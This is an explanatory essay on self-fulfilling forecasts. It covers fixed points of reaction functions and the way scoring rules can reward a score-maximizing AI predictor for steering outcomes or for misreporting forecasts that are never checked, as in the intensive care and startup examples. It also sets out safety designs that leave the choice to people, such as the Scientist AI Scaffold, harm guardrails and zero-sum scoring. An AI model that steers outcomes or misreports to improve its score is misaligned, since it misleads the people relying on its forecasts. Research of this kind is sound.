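# Leaving the choice among self-fulfilling forecasts to people

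## Why a forecast can have several self-fulfilling answers

A forecast about people can change what it describes, because people may act on it. Social scientists and computer scientists call such forecasts performative. Some make the outcome they predict less likely. For example, a hospital that sees a high predicted chance of readmission arranges follow-up care, and the patient stays well. Other forecasts help make themselves true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a bank whose model rates a borrower as likely to default. The bank charges more interest, and the higher payments can cause the default.

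When a forecast pushes the outcome strongly enough towards what it predicts, one question can have several answers that would each come true if announced. Choosing among them partly determines the outcome. That is awkward for a forecaster whose only job is to be accurate. It also worries people who design AI systems only to answer questions, since such a system would be deciding something about the world that nobody asked it to decide. Several designs try to leave the choice to people, to chance, or to a rule written beforehand. Judging these designs requires some understanding of why there are several answers.

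### The reaction function

Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces for some event, and let g(p) be the probability of the event after people have read p and acted on it. The map g is the reaction function. A forecast is self-consistent when g(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people react to it. Such a p is called a fixed point of g. If nobody reacts, g is constant, and its only fixed point is the probability the event would have had without an announcement.

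Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, supplies a small worked case. A founder asks a predictor how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and both the money that arrives and the effort everyone puts in depend on it. Heitzig gives the reaction an exact formula:

g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(−25p/12 − 25/36)

Heitzig invented this curve to illustrate the problem. The added term is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so announcing any of those three probabilities makes it true. (The term is also zero at −1/3, which is not a probability.) Any other announced probability would be wrong.

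| Announced p | Resulting g(p) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.050 | +0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.153 | −0.047 |
| 0.40 | 0.308 | −0.092 |
| 0.60 | 0.542 | −0.058 |
| 0.70 | 0.674 | −0.026 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.855 | +0.005 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.950 | −0.050 |

If the predictor gives no answer, the startup succeeds with probability 0.4, the no-information baseline. Announcing 0.4 would be inaccurate, because the chance drops to about 0.31 once the founder and her investors read it. If the predictor announces 0.31 instead, the chance drops to 0.23. Announcing each new value in turn lowers the chance to 0.17, then 0.14, until it settles at 0.1.

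Each round multiplies a small error by roughly the slope of g at the fixed point, so that slope determines whether such a series settles there or drifts away. The slope is about 0.49 at 0.1 and 0.79 at 0.9, so errors shrink and both fixed points are stable. At 0.8 the slope is about 1.17, so errors grow and the fixed point is unstable. Any first guess below 0.8 ends up at 0.1, and any first guess above 0.8 ends up at 0.9.

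Instability matters only when the forecaster keeps revising. A one-off forecast of 0.8 is still good, because someone who aims at 0.8 and announces 0.79 by mistake gets an event with probability 0.788. Every announcement from 0.7 to 0.97 is within three percentage points of the probability that follows it. Given realistic measurement error, nobody could fault a forecast for the startup in that optimistic range, or in a narrower range around 0.1.

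### One answer, several, or none

On a graph of g, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal, the line on which the outcome equals the announcement. A smooth self-negating reaction has exactly one, since a falling curve crosses a rising line once. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) state in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the fixed point is also unique if the reaction damps the announcement, meaning that a change in the announcement always produces a change in the outcome's probability that is smaller by some fixed factor.

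The curve can therefore have several separate fixed points only if it rises faster than the diagonal somewhere, so that raising the announced probability by one point raises the real probability by more than one point. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and under the example's formula, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be self-fulfilling. In the extreme case, g(p) = p, the event's probability always equals the announced one, so every number from 0 to 1 is self-consistent.

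If the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no self-fulfilling forecast. For example, a hospital might step in only when the announced readmission risk is at least 30 per cent. If the real risk is 40 per cent without its help and 20 per cent with it, any announcement below 30 per cent is too low and any announcement of 30 per cent or more is too high.

Whether a prediction fulfils or defeats itself depends a good deal on how people respond to one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a predicted traffic jam are hermits, and their behaviour tends to defeat the prediction. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, whose expectations fulfil themselves. Investors deciding whether to back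 the startup look much more like depositors than drivers.

### From Morgenstern to machine learning

Scholars first worried about the opposite problem, that no public forecast of social events could be right. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with authority would set off activity that made the forecast wrong. One of his illustrations was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes travels to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier stop. Moriarty can work that out too, which gives Holmes a reason to stay on to Dover, and the reasoning continues without end.

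Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices; Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, where voters may move toward the predicted winner or the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, retell the proof with a pencil and a square. The announced value runs along the bottom of the square and the resulting value up the side. The reaction curve has to start on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and finish on the right edge, at or below it. A pencil that draws the curve without leaving the paper must touch the diagonal, and wherever it does, the forecast comes true. In the startup case, the curve starts at 0.05, above the diagonal, and finishes at 0.95, below it. The argument needs only a bounded quantity and a continuous reaction. For several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

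Even when a correct announcement exists, the forecaster may never find it, because, as Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster has to know the reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. In richer settings, there may be no correct announcement at all. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a general model of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. However, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that an algorithm can learn from samples, efficiently and without knowing the reaction beforehand, to issue forecasts that match outcomes on average across a chosen collection of tests. This holds even if the reaction function has jumps, though the forecaster may have to randomise.

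The 1954 papers showed that a correct public forecast exists for a single event when the reaction to the forecast is smooth. They left open which forecast to announce when several are correct.

Machine learning researchers took up the subject in 2020, when Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues defined "performative stability". A model is performatively stable if it is the best available model for the data that its own deployment produces. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a single probability under a scoring rule that rewards honesty, this is the condition g(p) = p. Despite its name, performative stability does not imply that errors die out. In the startup case, 0.8 is performatively stable but is an unstable fixed point.

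Performative optimality is a different standard, met by the model with the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data that it would itself bring about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a predictor can do well either by learning the patterns in the world as it stands or by steering the world towards a state in which its errors are smaller. A self-consistent forecast can still do badly by this standard. Perdomo constructs a case in which the forecasts match outcomes perfectly yet explain none of the variation in them, and their loss is as high as that of any alternative. A forecaster might, for instance, turn every case into a coin flip by announcing 50 per cent for everybody, when a different announcement would have produced near-certainties.

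### What settles the choice

The selection rule is whatever determines which self-consistent forecast gets announced. It doesn't have to be a rule that anyone wrote down. The natural place to look for it is in how the forecaster is scored.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their honest probabilities, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Under the logarithmic score, a standard example, a forecaster who announces p receives ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Because both scores are negative, it is easier to flip the sign and call the result a loss, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Suppose an event has probability 0.4 regardless of the forecast. Announcing 0.4 gives an average loss of 0.673 nats, the lowest possible, while announcing 0.6 gives 0.754.

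The proviso fails when the report affects the event. At a self-consistent forecast, the real probability equals p, so the expected loss is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is the forecast's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.693, when p is 0.5. A forecaster that wants a good score therefore has a reason to prefer the self-consistent forecast closest to 0 or 1.

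Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein give a simple example in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Announcing an 80 per cent chance of A and 20 per cent of B would make those figures true, and so would announcing 30 per cent for A and 70 for B. The first forecast has an expected loss of 0.50 nats and the second 0.61, so a model that maximises its expected score announces the first. This makes A likely, though nobody asked for A. A model that only reports its honest estimates has no basis for choosing between the two.

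Training on historical records cannot distinguish the honest reporter from the score-maximizer. The forecasts made during training had no influence on those records, so both models would have given the same answers. Rubi and Johannes think there is some reason to expect training to produce the honest reporter, because the score-maximizer must also estimate the probabilities and then do extra calculation that does not improve its training score. This argument from simplicity seems plausible to me, but it still needs to be tested.

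(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The argument is plausible, but it rests on simplicity alone and no experiment backs it.")

In the startup case the score gives even less guidance. The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 are mirror images, and each carries an expected loss of 0.325 nats, against 0.500 for 0.8. A score-maximizer confined to self-consistent forecasts would discard 0.8 and then have no ground for choosing between a company that probably fails and one that probably succeeds. Squared error produces the same tie. A lopsided scoring rule would break it, but arbitrarily. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an exponential rule whose rewards rise with the probability of one named outcome: name "success" and the rule favours 0.9, name "failure" and it favours 0.1. (A maximizer free to announce anything may do better still with a number that is not self-consistent.)

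An honest forecaster doesn't choose a forecast for its score, but it still has to announce one. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss training methods that repeatedly adjust a forecast to the outcome it produced. These methods can reach a fixed point without favouring the high-scoring ones, and where they start helps to determine which one they reach. The founder's company ends up with one chance in ten if the search starts from the baseline of 0.4, and nine in ten if it starts from 0.85.

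Rubi and Johannes conjecture that readers will often filter out bad forecasts themselves, because people who read that a plan will end badly drop the plan, and the forecast doesn't come true. They note, however, that a bad outcome can survive when each person does best by going along with it, as when shareholders sell on a forecast of falling prices. The startup's 0.1 looks like such a case, since an investor who expects the others to stay away has good reason to stay away too.

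Heitzig accepts that a predictor will influence people, since they consult it for that purpose, but sees a danger in leaving it a choice that it could learn to make in favour of outcomes it prefers. Rubi and Johannes worry in particular about a preference for predictability, because the most predictable worlds may have no free or living people in them. Picking 0.9 over 0.8 is far less serious, and the extreme case would require a capable model that pursues its score outside training. But in both cases the model can steer the outcome because it chooses between forecasts, and it loses that opportunity if it never makes the choice.

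Four designs try to arrange that. In the first, people choose from a list of self-consistent forecasts. This suits the Scientist AI described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), where a trained Predictor only estimates probabilities and the choice arises in the Scaffold, the ordinary program that decides what to release. In the second, people choose an action after seeing a forecast of what would follow from each one. In the third, one of the self-consistent forecasts is selected at random. In the fourth, the system commits to its forecast before anyone can react to it.

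## People choose from a list of self-consistent forecasts

One way to keep a model from choosing is to ask it narrower questions. A program asks how likely the startup would be to succeed if the announced probability were 0.00, then 0.01, and so on up to 1.00, instead of just asking how likely it is to succeed. Each of these narrower questions has one answer. The program keeps the announced probabilities that match the model's answers and shows them to people, who pick one for the program to announce.

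The model would predict a probability of 0.308 if 0.40 were announced, so the program would drop 0.40 because the two numbers don't match. It would keep 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90. The founder would presumably pick 0.90, her investors would read it, and the company would have a 90% chance of success.

The program needs a rule for what counts as a match. If the model rounds its answers to whole percentages, fifteen announcements match the model's answers: 10 per cent and every whole percentage from 78 to 91. Between 80 and 90 per cent, the curve stays within half a percentage point of the diagonal, and rounding hides the difference. If the model gives more decimal places, the program can look for the points where the gap between answer and announcement changes sign. The list then returns to three entries, provided the program tries enough announcements to detect each change.

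Some experimental evidence suggests that an announcement can pull people towards it even when there was no good reason to make it. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI kept making the same prediction about each person. Their behaviour came to depend on which prediction they got. The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its predictions never changed and participants' opinion of its accuracy stayed at about 58 per cent. The rise came mainly from people predicted to take both boxes. This was a modest shift in a laboratory game. A question has several self-consistent forecasts only if people react more strongly than these participants seem to have done.

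People can pick only from the forecasts on the list, and the best outcome may not be among them. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) studies groups whose members decide whether to cooperate, and who succeed only if a large enough share of those around them cooperate. If nobody is indifferent between the options, a prediction of everyone's choices is self-fulfilling exactly when it describes a strict Nash equilibrium, where anyone who changed their choice alone would do worse. The prediction that nobody cooperates always qualifies when success takes more than one cooperator. In one of the paper's examples, it is the only prediction that qualifies, so it would be the only one on the list, even though another pattern of choices would let everybody succeed.

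### The Predictor supplies the curve

Few researchers have proposed anything like this list. Bengio and colleagues give the fullest published version as part of the Scientist AI, but there people write a selection rule beforehand instead of picking from the list themselves. The Scaffold searches the Predictor's estimates for self-consistent forecasts, applies the rule and releases the result.

Their Definition 3.41 states the condition that a released answer q should meet:

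q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate, y is the event, and x is the information that comes with the question. The "do" means somebody sets the released answer to q from outside. For the startup, the right-hand side is the Predictor's estimate of g(q), so the condition is the familiar g(q) = q.

Setting an answer is different from observing one. If the Predictor observed that it had released 0.9 for some company, it could infer that the company's accounts looked good, because good accounts lead it to release 0.9. If somebody sets the answer to 0.9, the number can still change what investors do next, but it carries no information about the accounts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that a hypothetical release alter only the Predictor's estimates of later events. A Predictor that confused setting with observing would overestimate the effect of high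 announcements, because good companies usually receive them. Its curve would be too steep, and the list might contain forecasts that would not come true. Heitzig notes that the confusion can arise only if the predictor models the process that generates its own answers. If an outside program supplies the hypothetical answers, observing and setting are equivalent.

For each q, the training data and the system's starting assumptions fix one correct estimate. This is what Bengio and colleagues mean when they describe the Predictor's target as unique. It has 101 separate questions to answer about the startup and never has to solve the equation. Several solutions appear only when the Scaffold looks for the places where the answers match the announcements. (Training also has to keep the effects of released answers from shaping the Predictor, which is the purpose of consequence-invariant training.)

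Learning the curve is harder than describing it. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, which is developing the system, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe training questions of the same "if you were to output q" form and call evaluating them accurately an open problem. Heitzig attributes the difficulty to the fact that outcomes are observed only for the report actually made. If the founder announces 0.9 and the company thrives, nobody finds out whether 0.1 would have sunk it. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions influence results, and adding those results to the training data. That should help the Predictor learn the general idea that predictions can influence results, but it's less clear that it would teach the Predictor how particular investors respond to a particular number.

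### What the Scaffold may use to choose

When there are several solutions, or none, Bengio and colleagues leave the matter to the Scaffold. Their Requirement 5.19 covers every selection made outside the Predictor, including breaking ties between self-consistent forecasts and deciding whether to release anything. Each must follow explicit, audited criteria. They accept these:

- the Predictor's training objective, measured on fixed data
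- calibration on the training data, meaning whether events given a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time
- results on fixed test suites
- the residual, meaning how far a candidate q lies from the probability that would follow its release
- the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so that the Scaffold may prefer the candidate less likely to lead to a specified harmful event

The training objective, calibration and test suites can't separate 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, because they grade the Predictor and the same Predictor produced all three candidates. The residual can't separate them either, since it is zero for each. If the estimated curve is slightly wrong, the residuals will differ slightly, but choosing on that basis would let estimation error decide the company's future. Harm is the only criterion left for choosing among them.

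In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a different tie-break that ignores consequences, such as taking the forecast that commits least about the future. If "commits least" means the highest entropy, the startup gets 0.8, the forecast that a score-maximizing model would discard first. The other document, which shares several authors with theirs, including Bengio and Richardson, allows the Scaffold to prefer less harmful consequences. Both rules are explicit, but they can lead to different forecasts.

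If no self-consistent forecast exists, the Scaffold can release one that approximately minimises the residual. This choice can determine whether a patient gets care. For example, the hospital intervenes when the announced readmission risk is at least 30 per cent, and its care cuts the real risk from 40 to 20 per cent. In whole percentages, announcing 30 misses by 10 points and announcing 29 misses by 11, so the Scaffold would announce 30 and the patient would get care. If the care were more effective and cut the risk to 15 per cent, announcing 30 would miss by 15 points, so the Scaffold would announce 29 and the patient would not get care.

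Which answer has the smallest residual also depends on the unit of measurement. In the original case, with the risk falling to 20 per cent, 29 becomes the closer answer if the residual is measured in log-odds instead of percentage points. Anyone who writes "smallest residual" into a rule has to specify the unit, and should probably check how that choice affects patients.

### The guardrail

A candidate forecast that passes the selection rule must also pass a guardrail, which checks whether releasing it would make some specified harm more likely. *AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the general approach with a software patch. An agentic program proposes installing the patch, and a deployment layer compares the predicted consequences with preset safety thresholds. Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to releasing a forecast.

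The designers specify a harmful event H. The Predictor estimates the probability of H twice, once supposing that the Scaffold releases q and once supposing that it releases no answer. The guardrail converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and subtracts the log-odds for no answer from the log-odds for releasing q. A negative difference counts as zero. If the difference reaches a threshold α, the Scaffold withholds q.

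Suppose a pension fund is one of the startup's investors, and the designers define H as a severe loss for that fund. The fund invests more when the forecast is more optimistic. The chances of such a loss in the table below are invented. The last two columns instead define H as the company's failure, and their values follow from the startup curve and its no-information baseline of 0.4.

| Released answer | Chance of severe pension-fund loss | Rise in log-odds | Chance that the company fails | Rise in log-odds |
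|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – | 0.60 | – |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.79 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 |

An α of 0.8 allows the odds of harm to rise by a factor of up to about 2.2. If H is the pension fund's loss, the guardrail blocks 0.90, and a rule that prefers the least harmful candidate picks 0.10. If H is the company's failure, the guardrail blocks 0.10 and the same rule picks 0.90, even though the Predictor's curve is identical.

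It can also matter whether the guardrail runs before or after the choice. Bengio and colleagues define it as a test of a forecast that the Scaffold has already chosen. Suppose the founder picks 0.90 and the guardrail blocks it to protect the pension fund. She then gets no forecast, and her chance of success is 0.4. If the program removed blocked entries before showing her the list, she could pick 0.80 and have twice that chance. The order makes no difference under the least-harm rule, because if the least harmful forecast fails the guardrail, all the others do too.

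Log-odds make the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters. Raising a risk from one in a million to three in a million adds 1.10, so the Scaffold would withhold the answer. Raising another risk from 50 to 65 per cent adds only 0.62, so the answer would go out. That may be what the designers want when H is a catastrophe, but it would be a strange way to treat ordinary business losses. (Bengio and colleagues also cut off probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1 to keep the logarithms finite, so changes below the cut-off do not register.)

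The estimates of harm will be uncertain too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier outline of the Scientist AI, recommends a more conservative threshold when the system is unsure of its estimate. Heitzig would have the guardrail use a range of harm probabilities and compare the upper end with the threshold.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge two further limitations. The first is that forecasts that are each acceptable to release can together have a large effect. If five forecasts each raise the log-odds of the pension fund's loss by 0.7, and the effects accumulate, the probability of the loss rises from 2 per cent to about 40 per cent. They therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment and suggest a running risk budget as one way to stay within it. The second limitation is their assumption that silence is the cautious option. In the hospital example,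 silence leaves the patient with a 40 per cent risk of readmission because nobody steps in.

### Picking each time or writing the rule first

A founder who picks from the list herself has to understand three possible futures well enough to prefer one, but she doesn't have to define harm or set a threshold. She can't choose well from the probabilities alone, since they leave out how much her investors could lose, how many people she would hire, and what happens to those employees if the company fails anyway. A useful list would put further forecasts beside each entry, made on the assumption that the program announces that entry. The Predictor could supply these the same way it supplies the curve.

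Somebody also has to decide who picks the forecast. The founder has an obvious interest in 0.90, and the pension fund's members might prefer 0.10. Rubi and Johannes mention prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a romantic partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either can affect whether anyone gets in touch. Letting the market's users vote on which forecast to publish would be odd, and letting the person choose would be almost as odd.

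Choosing a forecast each time also takes human attention. A ministry that asks for one economic forecast a month can hold a meeting to choose, but a service that answers thousands of questions an hour can't, and its users would probably start accepting the first one listed.

Writing the rule beforehand removes the need for a meeting and keeps people with money in the startup from picking after they have seen the candidates. But it requires more decisions in advance. The people writing the rule must name the harms, set α, choose the unit for residuals, decide which criterion takes priority, and provide for ties, all for questions they haven't seen. Auditors then need a record of the candidates, the estimates for each, and the criterion that decided between them. A free choice by the founder would not seem to satisfy Requirement 5.19, because auditors would have no explicit criterion to check.

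### Do human values come back in?

Rubi and Johannes raise an objection that applies to any rule for taking the better forecast. They imagine a trusted AI that forecasts the stock market, and whose forecast would come true whether it predicted a rise or a fall. Ideally it would give the forecast that is better for humanity, but somebody would have to specify what that means. An AI that acts on the world directly raises the same problem, and avoiding it was part of the appeal of a system that only answers questions.

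They prefer a forecaster that ignores the consequences of its forecast. It treats the rest of the world as fixed, so there is only one valid answer. They concede that such a forecaster is unlikely to arise by default and that nobody currently knows how to train one reliably. The forecaster could also recognise a copy of itself in the world it is predicting, work out what the copy would announce, and end up at a self-consistent forecast that nobody selected.

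Bengio and colleagues accept that the Scaffold chooses, and argue that its choices are safer because they are explicit. This is an improvement on a preference hidden in a model, which people might detect only by experiment. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test in which researchers tell a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment those people will run next and what the result will be. The researchers check whether the model leans towards simple experiments, then repeat the test after telling it that people will ignore the answer. With a written rule, a critic can read that the Scaffold is set to protect the pension fund, and argue that it should protect the founder's employees instead.

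The short list also limits the damage a badly written definition of harm can do. Such a definition can do a great deal of damage when a system searches every possible action for the one that scores best, but here it can only lead to a forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, or to no forecast. Bengio and colleagues write that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They don't think their design needs a definition that good, since the definition affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system. Requirement 5.19 also allows the Scaffold to use it to break ties, but picking the best of three forecasts is still very weak optimisation.

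That protection shrinks as the design scales up. Forecasts of many quantities at once can have far more self-consistent versions than a single probability has, and a rule that governs thousands of questions pushes all of them in the same direction. The guardrail also can't independently check for a mistaken definition, because it uses the same H. In the 2025 outline of the Scientist AI, the system would consider every plausible reading of a safety rule and block actions even if only some readings make them dangerous. This guards against ambiguous wording, but it doesn't help if the designers clearly wrote "pension fund" and forgot about the employees.

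The objection is much stronger against a rule written beforehand than against a person picking from a list. The founder can prefer one future for her company to another without a general account of what is good for humanity, just as she does when she decides whom to hire. Someone writing one rule for the startup, the hospital and the stock market needs something much closer to such an account. The rule may still be better than a model's hidden preferences, because people can see it and change it.

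An audit can't fully make up for a poor rule or a poor estimate. Auditors can confirm that the Scaffold considered three candidates and released the one with the lowest estimated harm, but not that the other two would have been worse, because nobody announced them.

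## People choose an action after seeing a forecast for each

Sometimes a forecast can affect the outcome only through one person's decision. Suppose the founder has to choose between plan A, selling to businesses, and plan B, selling to households, and keeps every forecast to herself. Her investors can't react to forecasts they never see, so a forecast can affect the company only by changing her choice. She can ask for a conditional forecast for each plan, an estimate of what would happen if she chose it. Say the company would succeed with probability 0.6 under plan A and 0.05 under plan B. Both forecasts stay correct whichever plan she chooses, because each assumes a particular choice.

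The founder sees a list of plans, each with one forecast, instead of a list of self-consistent forecasts. Whichever plan the founder picks, its forecast holds, and no program has to search for forecasts that remain correct once announced.

Conditional forecasts also work where no single forecast is self-consistent. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without the extra care and 20 per cent with it. As in the readmission example, no single number can be right, but a forecast that gives both risks is correct and would make the doctors' decision easy.

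### How scoring distorts the choice

The founder can check only the forecast for the plan she adopts. If she grades the predictor on that forecast alone, it can improve its score by misreporting the other plan's chance of success. Under the logarithmic score, honest forecasts lead her to plan A, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.67 nats. If the predictor instead reports 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B, she chooses plan B, and the company's chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.05. The predictor's expected loss falls to 0.20 nats because failure under B is nearly certain. Its false forecast for A is never scored, since nobody tries plan A.

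The intensive care unit has the same problem. Honest forecasts have an expected loss of 0.325 nats for untreated patients and 0.500 for treated ones. A score-maximizing predictor would therefore report a 90 per cent risk of death without extra care and an even higher risk with it. The doctors would withhold the care, 90 per cent of these patients would die instead of 20 per cent, and the forecast would look accurate.

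In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule removes this problem. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "success" and "failure" changes no one's score. Under any such rule, a decision-maker who relies on a single score-maximizing predictor and always takes the action with the best forecast is not guaranteed to choose the best action.

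### Giving every action a chance

Decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, suffer from a related distortion. The organiser runs a separate betting market for each possible action, takes the action with the most promising forecast and cancels the bets on the others. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager choosing between two software developers, here called Ana and Ben. The markets give Ana a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and Ben 80 per cent. An expert believes the right figures are 70 and 80. Because the markets pay for improvements to the current forecast, the expert can earn money by correcting Ana's figure but not Ben's. So the expert raises Ana's figure to 70 and pushes Ben's below it. The manager hires Ana, the bets on Ben are cancelled, and the expert is paid for correcting Ana's figure. Experts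 can therefore profit by steering the decision towards an action the market has misjudged, even if a better one is available.

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by having the decision-maker choose partly at random. She gives every action some chance of being chosen, then divides the score by the chosen action's probability. Suppose the founder adopts the better-looking plan 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent. The table gives the predictor's expected loss in nats.

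| Forecasts | Always the better-looking plan | 95:5, no weighting | 95:5, with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (A 0.6, B 0.05) | 0.673 | 0.649 | 0.872 |
| False (A 0.01, B 0.05) | 0.199 | 0.327 | 2.966 |

With randomizing alone, the false forecast still earns the better score. Weighting cancels out the chances of each plan being chosen, so the predictor's total expected loss is the sum of the expected losses for the two plans. The predictor can't reduce that total by changing which plan the founder favours. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant rarely marks unless those questions count for correspondingly more.

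Every version of this remedy must give each action some chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an action that has no chance of being chosen, they expect the same score from any given report, so the score can't induce each of them to report their own belief.

The founder keeps the forecasts honest by sometimes taking the worse plan, which at 95:5 lowers her chance of success from 0.6 to 0.573. She can reduce the drop by taking the worse plan less often, but then the weights grow. If she adopts plan B and it succeeds despite the forecast of 0.05, the predictor's loss is 3 nats before weighting. Weighting raises it to 60 if plan B had a 5 per cent chance of being chosen, and to 300 if it had a 1 per cent chance. When the experts are people, the weights apply to money. If a payment could reach £1,000 before weighting and the budget is £20,000, every action needs at least a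 5 per cent chance of being chosen. With ten actions, the decision-maker would get her favourite at most 55 per cent of the time.

One drawback for an AI model is the training data it needs, since Hudson points out that smaller chances require more examples. Chen and colleagues also concede that a manager who says she will sometimes hire the slower developer is "simply not credible". A hospital's promise to withhold effective treatment from one patient in a hundred would be harder to believe and much harder to defend.

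Randomizing is unnecessary if the score favours good outcomes. Suppose the founder pays the predictor 2p − p² if the company succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is its forecast for the plan she adopts. If the plan's real chance of success is q, the expected payment is highest when p = q, where it equals q². The predictor can expect at most 0.36 from plan A and 0.0025 from plan B, so it does best by reporting A honestly and making B look worse. Chen and colleagues show that such rules can get the best action from a single expert for a broad class of preferences, including those of anyone who maximises expected value. In the simplest version, a company choosing between solar and wind power offers its adviser a share of the profit.

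But this gives the predictor a stake in the outcome. Someone also has to put a value on each outcome, which is easy for success and failure but hard when the outcomes include injured customers or lost jobs. Hudson adds that the method can fail if an outcome changes the decision-maker's values or her ability to report them.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on their forecasts of an observable proxy for each action's consequences. For instance, the founder could survey businesses and households, score the predictor on its forecasts of the two surveys, and always take the plan that looks better. This works only as well as survey answers predict sales.

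### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson keeps the scoring rule symmetric and lets the founder always take the best-looking plan, but adds a second predictor. Each predictor receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

S_i = s(p_i, a) − (1/(n − 1)) × Σ s(p_j, a), summed over every other predictor j

Here a is the action taken, n is the number of predictors, and s(p_i, a) is the ordinary proper score for predictor i's forecast about that action. With two predictors, the contest is zero-sum.

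A predictor no longer gains by steering the founder towards a predictable plan, because predictability raises both predictors' ordinary scores by the same amount. Two honest predictors each end up with zero under either plan A or plan B. A predictor can gain only by being more accurate than its rival about the plan the founder adopts.

When the predictors disagree about a plan, the founder uses the more favourable forecast, and then she takes the plan that looks best. Hudson (2024), an earlier version of the paper, calls this an "optimistic" decision rule. Suppose both predictors report 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B. She takes B, and both score zero. But if either predictor switched to 0.6 for A, she would take A, and that predictor would gain 2.09 nats while the other would lose the same amount. The rule also discourages exaggeration. If both report 0.9 for B, she takes it. If one switches to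 0.05, she still takes B because the other reports 0.9, and the predictor that switched gains 1.99 nats.

Hudson proves that this works in general with two or more predictors. In every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports that no predictor could profitably change on its own, the decision-maker takes the action she would have chosen had she known the true probabilities. All the predictors report honestly about that action. The proof assumes that:

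- every predictor has the true probabilities for every action
- each predictor maximises its expected score and treats the other reports as fixed
- the decision-maker can rank the possible forecasts consistently and sticks to her decision rule

With exactly two predictors, she can average their forecasts instead of using the more favourable one, provided her preferences meet a standard condition that holds for anyone who maximises expected utility. Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule can achieve this for every possible set of preferences only if it has the zero-sum form, apart from a term that the predictor can't influence. Other ways of scoring are therefore unlikely to produce honest conditional forecasts by accident.

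The theorem guarantees less about the plans that the founder rejects. Both predictors could report 0.3 for plan B, and neither would lose anything. Such errors have a limit, because one predictor could exaggerate B's chance just enough to get B adopted and still beat the other on accuracy. In this example, though, that works only if the shared forecast for B is an underestimate below about one in 60 million. The limit is much tighter when the plans are close. If plan B's true chance were 0.55, a predictor could gain by exaggerating whenever the shared forecast was below about 0.50.

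A founder who wants reliable forecasts for several plans can choose at random among the ones she would be willing to adopt. The predictors then report honestly about all of them in equilibrium, under mild conditions on how she randomizes. This is much better than giving every action some chance of being chosen, because she never has to risk a plan she considers terrible.

### Training models to compete

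Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences chose the actions. Hudson deliberately rewarded steering during training by making each adjustment to the model account for how a different forecast would change the decision.

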